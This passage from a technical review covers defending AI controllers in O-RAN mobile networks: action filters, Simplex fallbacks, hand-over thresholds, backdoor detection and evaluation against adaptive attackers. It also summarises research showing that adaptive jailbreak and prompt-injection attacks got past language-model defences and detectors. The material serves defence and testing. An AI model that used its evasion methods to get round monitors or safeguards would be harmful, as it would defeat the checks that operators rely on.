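The five-second figure for isolation comes from how often Alimohammadi and colleagues checked xApps' code. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds could make up to 50 decisions with altered code before the next check. Each check takes about 6 milliseconds for their 8.5-megabyte xApp.

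Alimohammadi and colleagues tested only two of the responses they propose, dropping data and blocking an altered xApp. They did not block the base stations that sent malicious messages, because this would have stopped those stations' messages within seconds and kept the experiment from finishing. On a live network, the RIC would lose all telemetry from a blocked base station, including any accurate readings.

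### Fitting a response into the loop

Belter and Głąbowski point out that checking an action shares the loop's time with making the decision and carrying it out:

$$T_{\text{assurance}}\le T_{\text{control}}-T_{\text{decision}}-T_{\text{enforcement}}$$

Suppose an xApp has a 100-millisecond loop. Its model takes 2.35 milliseconds, like the smaller model from Chiejina and colleagues, and the base station takes 10 milliseconds to apply a command. That leaves about 88 milliseconds. With 500 phones, the telemetry and message checks take about 77 milliseconds, leaving 11 for the response. A simple limit on actions would fit, but *Plan2Cleanse*'s 26-millisecond search for a replacement action would not. With 50 phones, both would fit.

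These figures come from different computers, so the sum is only a rough guide. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running only essential checks before each action, doing slower analysis in parallel, and using its results in later decisions. The power-saving rApp has 15 minutes between decisions, so the slow analysis can usually finish in time.

### What TwinGuard blocks

A learned model can also choose the response. *TwinGuard* (Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network updated with live data. According to the University of Surrey's *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*, the twin updates every few milliseconds, and the learned model uses it to anticipate suspicious behaviour and stop attacks.

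The team tested TwinGuard on a simulated O-RAN network with several cells and on a virtual 5G network that used FlexRIC. The university reports that TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds in both. Gupta gives a figure of under 10 milliseconds. A response time near 100 milliseconds would suit an xApp with a one-second loop but could use up all of a 100-millisecond loop.

The university names two attacks, both floods. One sends fake signals to overwhelm the system that moves phones between cells, and the other uses a malicious application to bombard the RIC with data requests. Neither tries to mislead an AI controller with plausible false readings, so the results are little evidence of how TwinGuard would handle a cell that falsely reports a slightly lower load. The university also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much legitimate activity TwinGuard would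 block.

### A filter for the power-saving rApp

An action filter sits between the controller and the network and checks each command before it takes effect. For the power-saving rApp, the filter could refuse any switch-off that would push the coverage cell above a load of 70%. Assume for simplicity that all three cells in a sector have the same capacity, and that users of a sleeping cell all move to the coverage cell:

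1. The rApp proposes putting both capacity cells to sleep. The coverage cell's load is 35%, and the capacity cells' loads are 20% and 25%.
2. The filter adds them up. The coverage cell would have to carry 35 + 20 + 25 = 80%, so the filter refuses the command.
3. The filter tries a milder command. Putting only the first capacity cell to sleep would bring the coverage cell to 55%, so the filter allows that.
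4. The filter records the change. Repeated refusals for one sector are a reason to look for an attack or a fault there.

The filter has to check the total, because each capacity cell would have passed the test on its own.

The filter also needs data that the attacker cannot alter. If an attacker lowered both capacity cells' reported loads to 5%, the total would be only 45% and the filter would allow the original command. To prevent this, the filter could use the higher of each cell's reported load and a forecast from previous weeks. With forecasts of 22% and 24%, the total would be 81% and the filter would block the command. On an unusually quiet holiday, the same rule would keep a cell awake unnecessarily, which wastes energy but doesn't harm users.

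A digital twin can predict effects that are too complicated to predict by simple addition. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test each xApp action before the real network carries it out. It predicts a range of outcomes and allows the action only if the whole range is safe, with an error rate that the operator sets in advance. It also adjusts the twin as the real network changes.

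*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) warns that poisoned or replayed telemetry could make the twin diverge from the real network and lead to unsafe decisions. OpenTwin's error rate may not hold if an attacker chooses the live telemetry that keeps the twin up to date.

### The Simplex architecture

A filter that only blocks commands to switch cells off cannot help when the rApp wrongly leaves a cell asleep as demand rises. Another component must issue the wake-up command. The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller that takes over when it detects unsafe behaviour. Belter and Głąbowski explain that engineers first used this architecture where a high-performance controller could not provide the required guarantees itself. Neural Simplex, a later version by Phan and colleagues, uses a neural network as the advanced controller and a verified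 controller as the simpler one.

Applied to the power-saving rApp, Simplex could work like this:

1. The rApp normally decides which cells sleep.
2. A fallback controller runs alongside it and calculates its own commands from fixed thresholds, but does not send them.
3. A separate decision module monitors the coverage cell's load, users' speeds and any alarms.
4. If service is at risk or an attack seems likely enough, the decision module blocks the rApp's commands and sends the fallback's instead.
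5. The decision module checks that the base station has actually applied the new commands.
6. The rApp regains control only after the operator's conditions for its return have been met.

The fifth step matters because a success message does not prove that a command took effect. On the *OpenTwin* testbed, the RIC received confirmation of a control request that the base station had never applied. After a wake-up command, better evidence would be users appearing on the capacity cell and load falling on the coverage cell.

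The decision module must also switch early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. Suppose the coverage cell's load is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, a sleeping cell takes five minutes to wake, and service deteriorates above 85%. The load will rise 10 points while the cell wakes, so the fallback must take over by 75%. If the decision module checked only every 15 minutes, the load could rise another 30 points between checks, and the safe hand-over point would drop to 45%. Checking every minute would let the rApp stay in control much longer.

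### When to hand over

A hand-over can also be worthwhile before any harm is visible. Suppose the fallback costs 5% of throughput, a successful attack on the AI controller costs 40%, and the fallback stops the attack. If $p$ is the probability that an attack is under way, keeping the AI controller has an expected cost of $40p$. Handing over always costs 5, so the operator should hand over when

$$40p>5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{5}{40}=12.5\%$$

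The operator can update $p$ after each alarm with Bayes' rule. With $d$ again the share of attacked windows that the detector catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Suppose the initial probability of an attack is 1%, perhaps because someone has recently broken into a supplier's systems. A weak detector goes off in 50% of attacked windows and 5% of normal ones, so its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 10. One alarm raises the probability to 9.2%, which is not enough to justify handing over control. A second alarm from an independent detector of the same quality raises it to 50%, and the operator should then hand over.

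| Initial probability | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Two alarms of this quality are enough only if the initial probability of an attack is above about 1 in 700. The earlier false-alarm calculation used a rate of one attacked window in 10,000, and at that rate the operator would need four alarms.

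The alarms also have to be independent. Suppose both detectors read the same faulty counter, so that once the first has raised an alarm, the second does so 60% of the time during an attack and 50% of the time otherwise. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2. Starting from 1%, the probability of an attack rises to 10.8% after both alarms, which is still below the threshold.

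A milder response can be worthwhile on weaker evidence. Suppose replacing the suspect readings reduces throughput by 0.5% and prevents half of the damage from an attack, which saves 20 points. Replacing them is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above $0.5/20=2.5\%$. With an initial probability of 1%, the operator would replace the readings after the first alarm and hand over control after the second.

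The 12.5% threshold also assumes that the fallback and the attack would last equally long. If an investigation keeps the fallback in place for four hours, but other safeguards would have stopped the attack within one, the threshold rises to $(5\times4)/(40\times1)=50\%$. Even with equal durations, the threshold rises if the attack partly succeeds against the fallback. It would be about 17% if the fallback lost 15% under attack instead of 5%.

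### Attackers who trigger the fallback

An attacker who cannot fool the AI controller may still be able to set off false alarms. In the example, the network loses 5% of its throughput for as long as the attacker keeps this up. With the power-saving rApp, the network would mainly lose the extra energy savings. The attacker may also plan to exploit the fallback, whose fixed thresholds are easier to predict than a learned model. Or the attacker could be using the false alarms to wear down the staff, so that they turn off the detector before the real attack.

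Blocking a base station gives an attacker who can alter its telemetry even more influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a policy under which the RIC blocks the source of telemetry that deviates significantly from normal. They also expect attackers to alter data between the base station and the RIC, and such an attacker could get an honest station blocked by greatly exaggerating its readings. Their live tests included altered readings, but the RIC only dropped the false data. They did not test how often blocking would cut off an honest station.

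The main remedy is to delay any disruptive response until there is evidence from a source that the attacker is unlikely to control. If a cell's reported load looks false, traffic figures from the core network could provide that evidence. Until it arrives, the operator can replace the suspect readings and leave the base station connected.

The operator should also limit the fallback to the affected area. If alarms come from 4 of 400 similar cells and the fallback lowers throughput in those cells by 5%, total throughput falls by only 0.05%. But if the operator suspects that the model itself may be compromised, for example by a backdoor, the fallback has to cover every cell the model controls.

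Finally, staff should look for whoever is causing repeated alarms. If a detector automatically became less sensitive after many false alarms, an attacker could easily disable it by triggering them.

### Switching back and forth

If the estimated probability of an attack stays near the threshold, control can pass back and forth repeatedly. Suppose six checks, 15 minutes apart, give 9%, 14%, 11%, 13%, 10% and 14%. With a single threshold of 12.5%, control would change five times in 75 minutes. Each change might wake cells or put them to sleep, which moves users and disturbs the telemetry that the detectors rely on.

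The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. If the fallback takes over above 12.5% and the rApp returns only below 3%, the same six checks cause one switch. A minimum time in fallback also helps when an attacker alternates between active and quiet periods.

However, a long minimum fallback period makes it easier for an attacker to keep the rApp out of service. If every alarm led to two hours in fallback, an attacker could keep it out indefinitely by provoking one alarm every two hours. The operator can end the period early if independent data shows that the original readings were correct. The rApp could then resume control of a few cells at a time, with the action filter still in place, so that if the attack were not over, only a small area would be affected.

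### A fallback that reads the same false data

A simpler controller can make the same mistake as the AI controller if both use the same telemetry. Suppose a capacity cell has a true load of 50%, but an attacker makes it report 8%. A fallback that puts cells to sleep below 10% load would switch it off, just as an rApp using the same false reading would. Switching to the fallback would then reduce throughput without stopping the attack.

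The fallback should use different data from the AI controller wherever possible. It could follow a timetable based on trusted records, or switch cells on when users' speeds fall. It could also keep every capacity cell on, which needs no telemetry, so false load readings could not make it switch off a cell. On China Mobile's figures, this would lose the whole saving of about 27% to 34%, while a conventional fallback would lose 5 to 13 percentage points. An operator could therefore keep the suspect cells on for the first hour or two, then return to fixed thresholds once it has checked the telemetry.

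The decision module needs independent data for the same reason, or the attacker could prevent the hand-over. The fallback's settings also need protection. In the arrangement that Bouton and colleagues describe, the rApp resets the thresholds that the base station uses. If the base station kept those thresholds after a hand-over, it would still be following the attacker's settings, so it should store a separate set that the rApp cannot change.

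### When several controllers respond at once

A sensible response for one controller can interfere with another's. Suppose an alarm makes the power-saving fallback wake a capacity cell, while a traffic-steering xApp holds its last safe setting and keeps sending users to the coverage cell. The capacity cell then uses energy but does little to relieve congestion.

Existing O-RAN methods for handling conflicts mostly follow fixed rules. Belter and Głąbowski note that some suppress selected actions and others restore old settings after performance has already fallen. They propose an assurance layer that checks actions from all the controllers before they reach the network. The layer stores each decision as

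$$d_i=(a_i,\alpha_i,\delta_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the action, $\alpha_i$ is the set of conditions that must hold for it to be safe, and $\delta_i$ lists the resources and other controllers it depends on. Approval lasts only while those conditions hold.

The conditions can come from the operator's rules, such as a maximum load. For a model whose reasoning is hidden, the layer can also record the network's state when the model makes a decision and check whether that state has changed. Further conditions can come from methods that estimate which inputs influenced the model, and from a record of when its past decisions worked well or badly.

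In Belter and Głąbowski's main example, an energy controller decides to switch off a radio carrier because traffic is low. Before the command takes effect, another controller predicts a rise in demand and asks for more capacity. The first decision was reasonable, but its conditions no longer hold. The assurance layer has several options:

- Modify the command, so that the carrier reduces its power but stays available.
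- Delay the command until the expected rise in demand has passed.
- Reject the command if the conflict continues.
- Reactivate the carrier if it has already switched off.

How the layer handles a conflict between controllers depends on each controller's priority, how much harm the conflict could cause, how easily the layer can reverse the action, and how much time remains. Keeping services running would normally take priority over saving energy. If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action. The layer can reverse an action later only if it has saved the previous settings and a procedure for restoring them. Some changes, such as moving a service to another computer, may need a separate corrective action because the layer cannot simply undo them.

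When time allows, the layer could instead tell the controllers about the conflict and let them revise their decisions. *Service-oriented Attention HAPPO for xApps Coordination in Digital Twin Enabled AI-RAN* (He, Shojafar and Tafazolli, 2026) reports that synchronising xApps in real time adds communication and delay, and becomes harder as their number grows. For example, comparing every pair of 20 controllers takes 190 comparisons. Belter and Głąbowski would reduce the work by comparing only controllers that depend on the same resources.

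Belter and Głąbowski have not tested the proposal, and their model does not include an attacker. An attacker could exploit the priorities by faking a forecast of high demand to block energy saving all night. A compromised high-priority controller could do more damage because it would overrule the others. To limit both risks, the operator could require independent evidence for any forecast that overrides another controller, and apply action filters to every controller, whatever its priority.

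The proposal also leaves open what to do when two controllers are equally important or pursue goals that are hard to compare. For the most likely alarms, the operator can avoid that problem by choosing a joint fallback in advance. In the earlier example, that fallback would wake the capacity cell and let the steering xApp send users there.

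## Measuring whether a defence works

The studies of hardening, backdoor filters, detectors and fallbacks each chose their own attacks, measures and test networks, so their results are hard to compare. Many also tested only attackers who took no account of the defence. The following procedure suits any of these defences:

1. Write down the claim and the threat model. For example: an attacker who can change one cell's load reports by up to 20 percentage points cannot keep a busy capacity cell asleep for more than 15 minutes.
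2. Choose the measures and the pass marks before seeing any results.
3. Run the controller with no attack and no defence.
4. Run it under attack with no defence.
5. Run it under attack with the defence.
6. Run it with the defence but no attack.
7. Give the finished defence to an attacker who knows how it works, and let that attacker try to break it.

Steps 3 to 6 should use the same traffic, so that any difference comes from the attack or the defence. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports three conditions: normal operation, an attack, and an attack on the filtered controller. Running the defence without an attack shows how much the defence itself impairs normal operation. *Plan2Cleanse* includes a useful control in which a backdoored controller runs without its trigger, since any failure in that run must have another cause.

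### Measuring harm and recovery

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

An attack's measured success rate depends on whether an attempt means a single decision or a whole run. If an attack causes a harmful action in 2% of decisions, and the decisions are independent, about 64% of 50-decision runs will include at least one harmful action. If the controller sometimes chooses the harmful action without an attack, the evaluation should also report how often that happens.

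The defence success rate (DSR) is the proportion of successful attacks that the defence prevents:

$$\text{DSR}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{without defence}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{with defence}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{without defence}}}$$

A defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 6% has a DSR of 90%, as does one that cuts it from 2% to 0.2%. The remaining risk is 30 times higher in the first case, so a paper should report the attack success rates with and without the defence as well as the DSR.

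Neither rate shows how much service the network lost. Suppose the four runs of the power-saving rApp produce these returns:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 100 | 40 |
| With the defence | 97 | 88 |

Return recovery, the main measure in *ORAN-DEFEND*, is then

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{88-40}{100-40}=80\%$$

The loss in normal running is

$$\text{Normal loss}=\frac{100-97}{100}=3\%$$

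The defence gains 48 points during an attack and loses 3 points the rest of the time. If $q$ is the share of time under attack, its average benefit is positive only when $48q>3(1-q)$, which means $q$ must be above 5.9%. Few networks are under attack that often. A defence can still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare but severe failure, such as a whole district losing service, but the return must give enough weight to that failure.

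Percentages of return also become meaningless when the normal return is close to zero, as it was in *ORAN-DEFEND*. Throughput, dropped connections or energy use would be easier to interpret.

Worst-case service is the lowest service that the defended controller $\pi_{\text{def}}$ provides under any attack $a$ in the tested set $\mathcal A$:

$$W=\min_{a\in\mathcal A}J(\pi_{\text{def}};a)$$

For a mobile network, $J$ could be the throughput of the slowest 5% of users, because a network-wide average can hide one failed sector.

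A real attacker can also choose a different attack for each situation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends using the result of the most damaging attack on each input before averaging. Suppose one attack disrupts 30 of 100 evening peaks, and another disrupts a different 30. Separate results would show 70 peaks unharmed by each attack, but an attacker who picks the right one each evening would leave only 40 unharmed.

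### Measuring detection

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm:

$$D=t_{\text{alarm}}-t_{\text{attack}}$$

The average detection delay leaves out attacks that the detector never catches. The share of attacks caught before they do serious harm is a more useful measure. For example, if a congested coverage cell starts dropping users after 20 minutes, an alarm after 25 minutes is too late.

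Some theoretical guarantees of attack detection don't limit how long detection takes. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that detects attacks and avoids false alarms with high probability, even if the attacker repeatedly starts and stops. The guarantee requires the controller to have a certain information advantage over the attacker, and it holds as the observation time grows without limit, so an operator would still need to measure the delay.

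If a detector checks one window every $\Delta$ seconds and has a false-alarm rate $f$, the average time between false alarms is

$$T_{\text{false}}=\frac{\Delta}{f}$$

With a 100-millisecond loop and a rate of 1%, that is ten seconds.

Papers often give a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of these operating figures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. In *ORAN-DEFEND*'s main test, the alarm's lowest AUROC was 0.98. Even a score that high doesn't guarantee that a detector works well at a usable threshold, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms.

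Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 checks 400 cells every 15 minutes, as in the earlier false-alarm example. Assume that scores for clean and attacked readings follow bell curves with the same spread. The threshold then determines the results:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Attacked readings caught | Average delay for an attack on one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 384 | 72% | 6 minutes |
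| 0.1% | 38 | 43% | 20 minutes |
| 0.01% | 4 | 21% | 57 minutes |
| 0.0026% | 1 | 13% | 1 hour 43 minutes |

At the top of the table, staff would have to investigate a false alarm about every four minutes. At the bottom, an attacker could disrupt most of an evening peak before the first correct alarm. The delays also hold only if successive readings are independent. An attack that gets a low score once may keep getting low scores, so the real delay could be much longer.

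A detector with this AUROC could still trigger a low-overhead automatic check, but its alerts would be a poor reason to hand control to a fallback.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. If developers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack to test it. The paper compares the final attack to test data, which developers hold back until a model is finished.

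This kind of testing became common in research on image classifiers. Almost no defence papers included it in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although some kept part of their protection. The developers of 12 confirmed the results.

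The new attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques. Most of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, but had often reused an attack on an earlier defence or given their attack the wrong goal. One defence had a separate detector for each possible answer. Its developers tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker only needed to fool the one for the answer they wanted. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted only that detector, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

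Another defence, ME-Net, hid random parts of each image and then reconstructed them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the attack's calculations over 40 random choices, which cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieved alone. A test that ignores randomness can likewise make a controller that varies at random look safer than it is.

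Tramèr and colleagues conclude that old attacks are useful only as a basic check, since someone can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. They also found that automated tools were not enough. AutoAttack, a leading tool at the time, only partly succeeded against two defences that the researchers broke completely.

The same problem appeared again in language-model security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in text the model reads. None of the defences withstood the attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

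| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to give it more attention | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag malicious text | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

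The figures for PIGuard and MELON are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests differed, so the table does not rank the defences.

The defences failed for several reasons. Rewording a prompt or training on a fixed set of attacks did little against new attacks. Detectors were neural networks too, so an attacker who could see their scores could search for text they would let through. MELON relied on the attacker not knowing its hidden task, but an attack on another language model succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

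Some defences also greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 74% of these tasks with no defence but only 39% with PIGuard. Attack success rates alone would not show this loss.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. It still shows that a failed automated attack is weak evidence of safety.

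Automated attackers can also exploit a badly chosen measure. In one test, an attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase until the model copied it, which showed little about the defence. An attacker targeting a network controller might likewise lower the controller's numerical reward without slowing any user's connection. Testers should check whether a sample of the attacks scored as successful worsened users' service.

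### What carries over to controllers

Attack success rates on image and language models do not predict how often attacks on a network controller would succeed. Nasr and colleagues' search could use any text and make up to 800 attempts per scenario. An attacker using a dishonest cell can change only that cell's readings, has to act within the control loop and may attract attention with each failed attempt. The attacker could, however, practise on an imitation of the model first. Gajjar and colleagues got past distillation and adversarial training this way.

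The testing method does carry over. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a baseline, to be followed by attacks designed around the defence. For a controller with a telemetry detector, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\text{harm}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \rho(x+\delta)\le\tau,\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold. A test of MARRS, the detector from the *Rogue Cell* study, would look for false reports that attract phones while keeping the rebuilding error below the threshold. A test of a watermark would reveal its strength and method to the attacker but keep each new random number secret.

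Evidence from related fields suggests that learned detectors for telemetry have similar weaknesses. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba (2019) used an autoencoder to turn suspicious sensor readings into normal-looking ones. The attack worked against three types of neural-network detector, including autoencoders and LSTMs, and ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

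Hardened reinforcement-learning controllers can fail against new attacks. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), three hardened controllers for the Atari game BankHeist averaged 12 points or fewer when an attacker altered every observation. An ordinary controller scored 680 without an attack.

Neither result involves a mobile network, so they show what to test but not what would happen in one. MARRS and *ORAN-DEFEND*'s autoencoder still need such tests.

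The label "adaptive" also needs checking. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a backdoor detector against triggers designed to look normal to it, but updated the detector before measuring its performance. The updated detector achieved an AUROC of 0.837 on the Atari game Breakout. The triggers had not been redesigned to evade this updated version, which a real attacker could study before trying again.

### Why replayed data is not enough

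In a replay test, researchers feed recorded telemetry to the controller and check its decisions. Those decisions cannot affect the next reading, because that reading is already in the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or real network carries out each decision, and the next reading reflects the result.

Suppose a capacity cell has a true load of 60% at 6 p.m. An attacker falsifies one reading as 5%, and the power-saving rApp puts the cell to sleep. The test covers the next two hours, or eight decisions:

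| Test | What the rApp sees next | Apparent length of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The recorded load of 60% | 15 minutes |
| Closed loop without a wake-up rule | A true load of 0%, because the cell is asleep | Up to two hours |
| Closed loop with a fast wake-up rule | The load after the cell wakes | Possibly seconds |

The replay gives one wrong decision out of eight in every case. This underestimates the harm if the sleeping cell's zero reading keeps the cell asleep, and overestimates the harm if the base station corrects the mistake quickly.

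Closed-loop effects can also change a detector's results. *PolicyGuard* reports that its detector resisted attack partly because the harmful actions changed later observations and made the run look abnormal. In a mobile network, congestion on a coverage cell could expose an attack in the same way, but a replay test would not contain that evidence.

The test should continue after the attack ends. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies a controller that keeps learning while it divides radio capacity between network slices. Jamming lowers the controller's rewards and distorts what it learns. When the jamming stops, the controller recovers only gradually, as it gains new experience. The time until service returns to normal is therefore another useful measure for controllers that learn during operation.

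Replaying months of clean records from a live network may still give a better estimate of false alarms than a simulator, provided the controller under test would have made the same decisions as the one that ran at the time. Replay is also accurate up to the first decision that differs from the recorded one. After that, the recording no longer shows how the network would have behaved.

### How many runs are enough

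A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence has no failures in 80 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3.7%. For $n$ runs without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

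| Independent runs with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If each run represents a day of operation under attack, a failure rate of 3.7% would mean failure on about 13 days in a year of continuous attack. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate. If the tester then fixes the defence, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested a different version.

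The runs must also be independent. *ORAN-DEFEND*'s 80 episodes came from eight trials of ten episodes each. If all ten episodes in a trial always succeeded or failed together, the test would provide only eight independent results, and the limit would be 31%. The correct limit probably lies between 31% and the limit for 80 independent episodes. Counting all 4,000 decisions separately would give a limit below 0.1%, which would be far too low because decisions within an episode share the same trigger and follow one another in time.

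### Failures that random tests miss

Even if a defence succeeds in 3,000 independent trials, the result supports a claim only about the attacks in the test. If testers choose at random from ten known attacks, they learn nothing about how the defence handles an eleventh. Testing can also miss weaknesses within one type of attack. If an attack works with only one in 10,000 possible settings, 3,000 random runs have a 26% chance of finding that setting, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

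Rare-event simulation can explore unlikely situations with fewer runs. Consider the earlier example of a backdoor trigger that requires three cells' loads to fall in narrow bands, with a combined probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of encountering it. A method called splitting works in stages:

1. Run 1,000 simulations and keep the roughly ten in which the first cell's load falls in its band.
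2. Copy those ten to make 1,000 new simulations, then keep the ones in which the second cell also reaches its band.
3. Repeat this for the third cell, and multiply the three success rates to estimate the overall probability.

This takes an estimated 3,000 simulations, though that figure could easily be off by half. Testers also need to know which partial results bring them closer to a failure. A backdoor may have no visible effect until all three loads are in place, so testers couldn't use the controller's decisions or its reward to guide the search.

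*Plan2Cleanse* mentions REStore, which uses rare-event simulation to recover triggers from backdoored classifiers. Failing to find a trigger with either REStore or *Plan2Cleanse*'s own search is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

A certified bound covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody tested. Randomised smoothing and formal verification can provide such bounds for a model's decisions, but only for input changes up to a stated size. A limit enforced outside the model, such as the cap on sleeping cells, also holds for larger changes and for backdoors.

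### A checklist for published claims

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) present REGUARD, which they built to find and correct avoidable failures in learned controllers. They tested it on Pensieve (which chooses video quality), Sage (which controls congestion) and Park (which distributes jobs between servers). REGUARD is a useful case for a checklist because its developers did several things well, but its results could be mistaken for proof of security.

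REGUARD searches for network conditions $e$ that produce the largest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the controller:

$$R(e)=J(\pi_e^*;e)-J(\pi;e)$$

Regret is the gap between a controller's performance and that of the best possible policy. It is small on a broken link where every controller performs badly, but large on a link that a simpler controller could use well. For instance, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a standard congestion controller. Since the best possible policy is too hard to compute, REGUARD compares the learned controller with the best of several established methods.

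REGUARD then compares what the two controllers did and writes simple rules for the risky situations. It corrects the learned controller's action only when a rule matches the current observations.

| Question to ask | Answer for REGUARD |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker or environment change? | Network conditions such as bandwidth and packet loss, within limits set by the operator. The search does not include false telemetry. |
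| Does the main measure reflect service? | Yes. It compares performance with what another controller could achieve under the same conditions. |
| How large is the failure, and how much remains? | The three controllers lost 43% to 64% of achievable performance. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap, which leaves a loss of roughly 6% to 13%. |
| What does the defence cost in normal running? | Hè and colleagues report that normal performance stayed the same or improved slightly. |
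| Can the defence act in time? | Yes, according to the paper. The rules fit within each controller's decision time. |
| Did the tests include cases that the developers had not used to build the defence? | Yes. Protected controllers also did better on difficult conditions found by three other methods. |
| Did an attacker try again after the defence was complete? | Partly. REGUARD searched again for failures in the protected controllers and found much smaller gaps, but this was the same search method that had produced the rules. |
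| Was the test closed-loop? | Yes. The search interacted with the environments in which the controllers had trained, so it may miss problems that appear only elsewhere. |
| Do the results support a failure rate? | No. The search looks for bad cases instead of sampling ordinary ones, so it does not show how often failures occur. |
| What does the guarantee cover? | The worst gap is at least as large as the one found. It could be larger. |
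| Are the figures consistent? | Mostly. The abstract says that REGUARD found gaps up to 6 times larger than those from other methods, while the introduction says up to 7. |

If REGUARD finds conditions in which the learned controller scores 40 and an established method scores 90, the worst gap is at least 50 points, though other conditions might produce a gap of 70. The paper also limits how far the true worst gap can exceed the one found, but an operator would need to know the errors in both the search and the comparison method to calculate a maximum gap.

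There is good evidence that REGUARD improves reliability under difficult network conditions, but little evidence that it resists an attacker who falsifies telemetry. Its rules use the same observations as the controller, so a false packet-loss figure could cause errors in both. To test this threat, researchers could extend the search to cover false readings as well as network conditions, measure the service users actually receive, and repeat the search after every change to the rules.

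## Moving a defence into a live network

A defence that works in a simulator can still fail in service, because real traffic, radio equipment and staff differ from those in a laboratory. An operator can limit the damage by introducing the defence in stages, with a pass condition for each. The examples here use a power-saving rApp that controls 400 capacity cells in 200 sectors. Its defences are a telemetry detector, a filter that refuses unsafe commands, and a fallback controller with fixed thresholds.

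### Six stages

A simulator calculates the behaviour of the whole network. An emulator connects the real control software to imitation base stations and phones, and a radio testbed adds real radio equipment. In shadow mode, the defence receives live telemetry and records what it would do, but cannot act. The pass conditions below are examples, and each operator would set its own.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Example pass condition |
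|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Faulty logic, and rare failures across thousands of runs | Problems that the simulator's simplifications hide | No failures in 3,000 independent attacked runs, including adaptive attacks |
| Emulator | Whether the real software responds in time under heavy load | How radio signals and real phones behave | The fallback takes over within one control loop at twice the normal peak load |
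| Radio testbed | Whether base stations apply commands and phones respond | Effects among many cells and users | 300 wake-up commands, each followed by phones joining the woken cell |
| Shadow mode | False alarms on real traffic | The results of commands that nobody carried out | At most one false alarm a day across 400 cells for four weeks |
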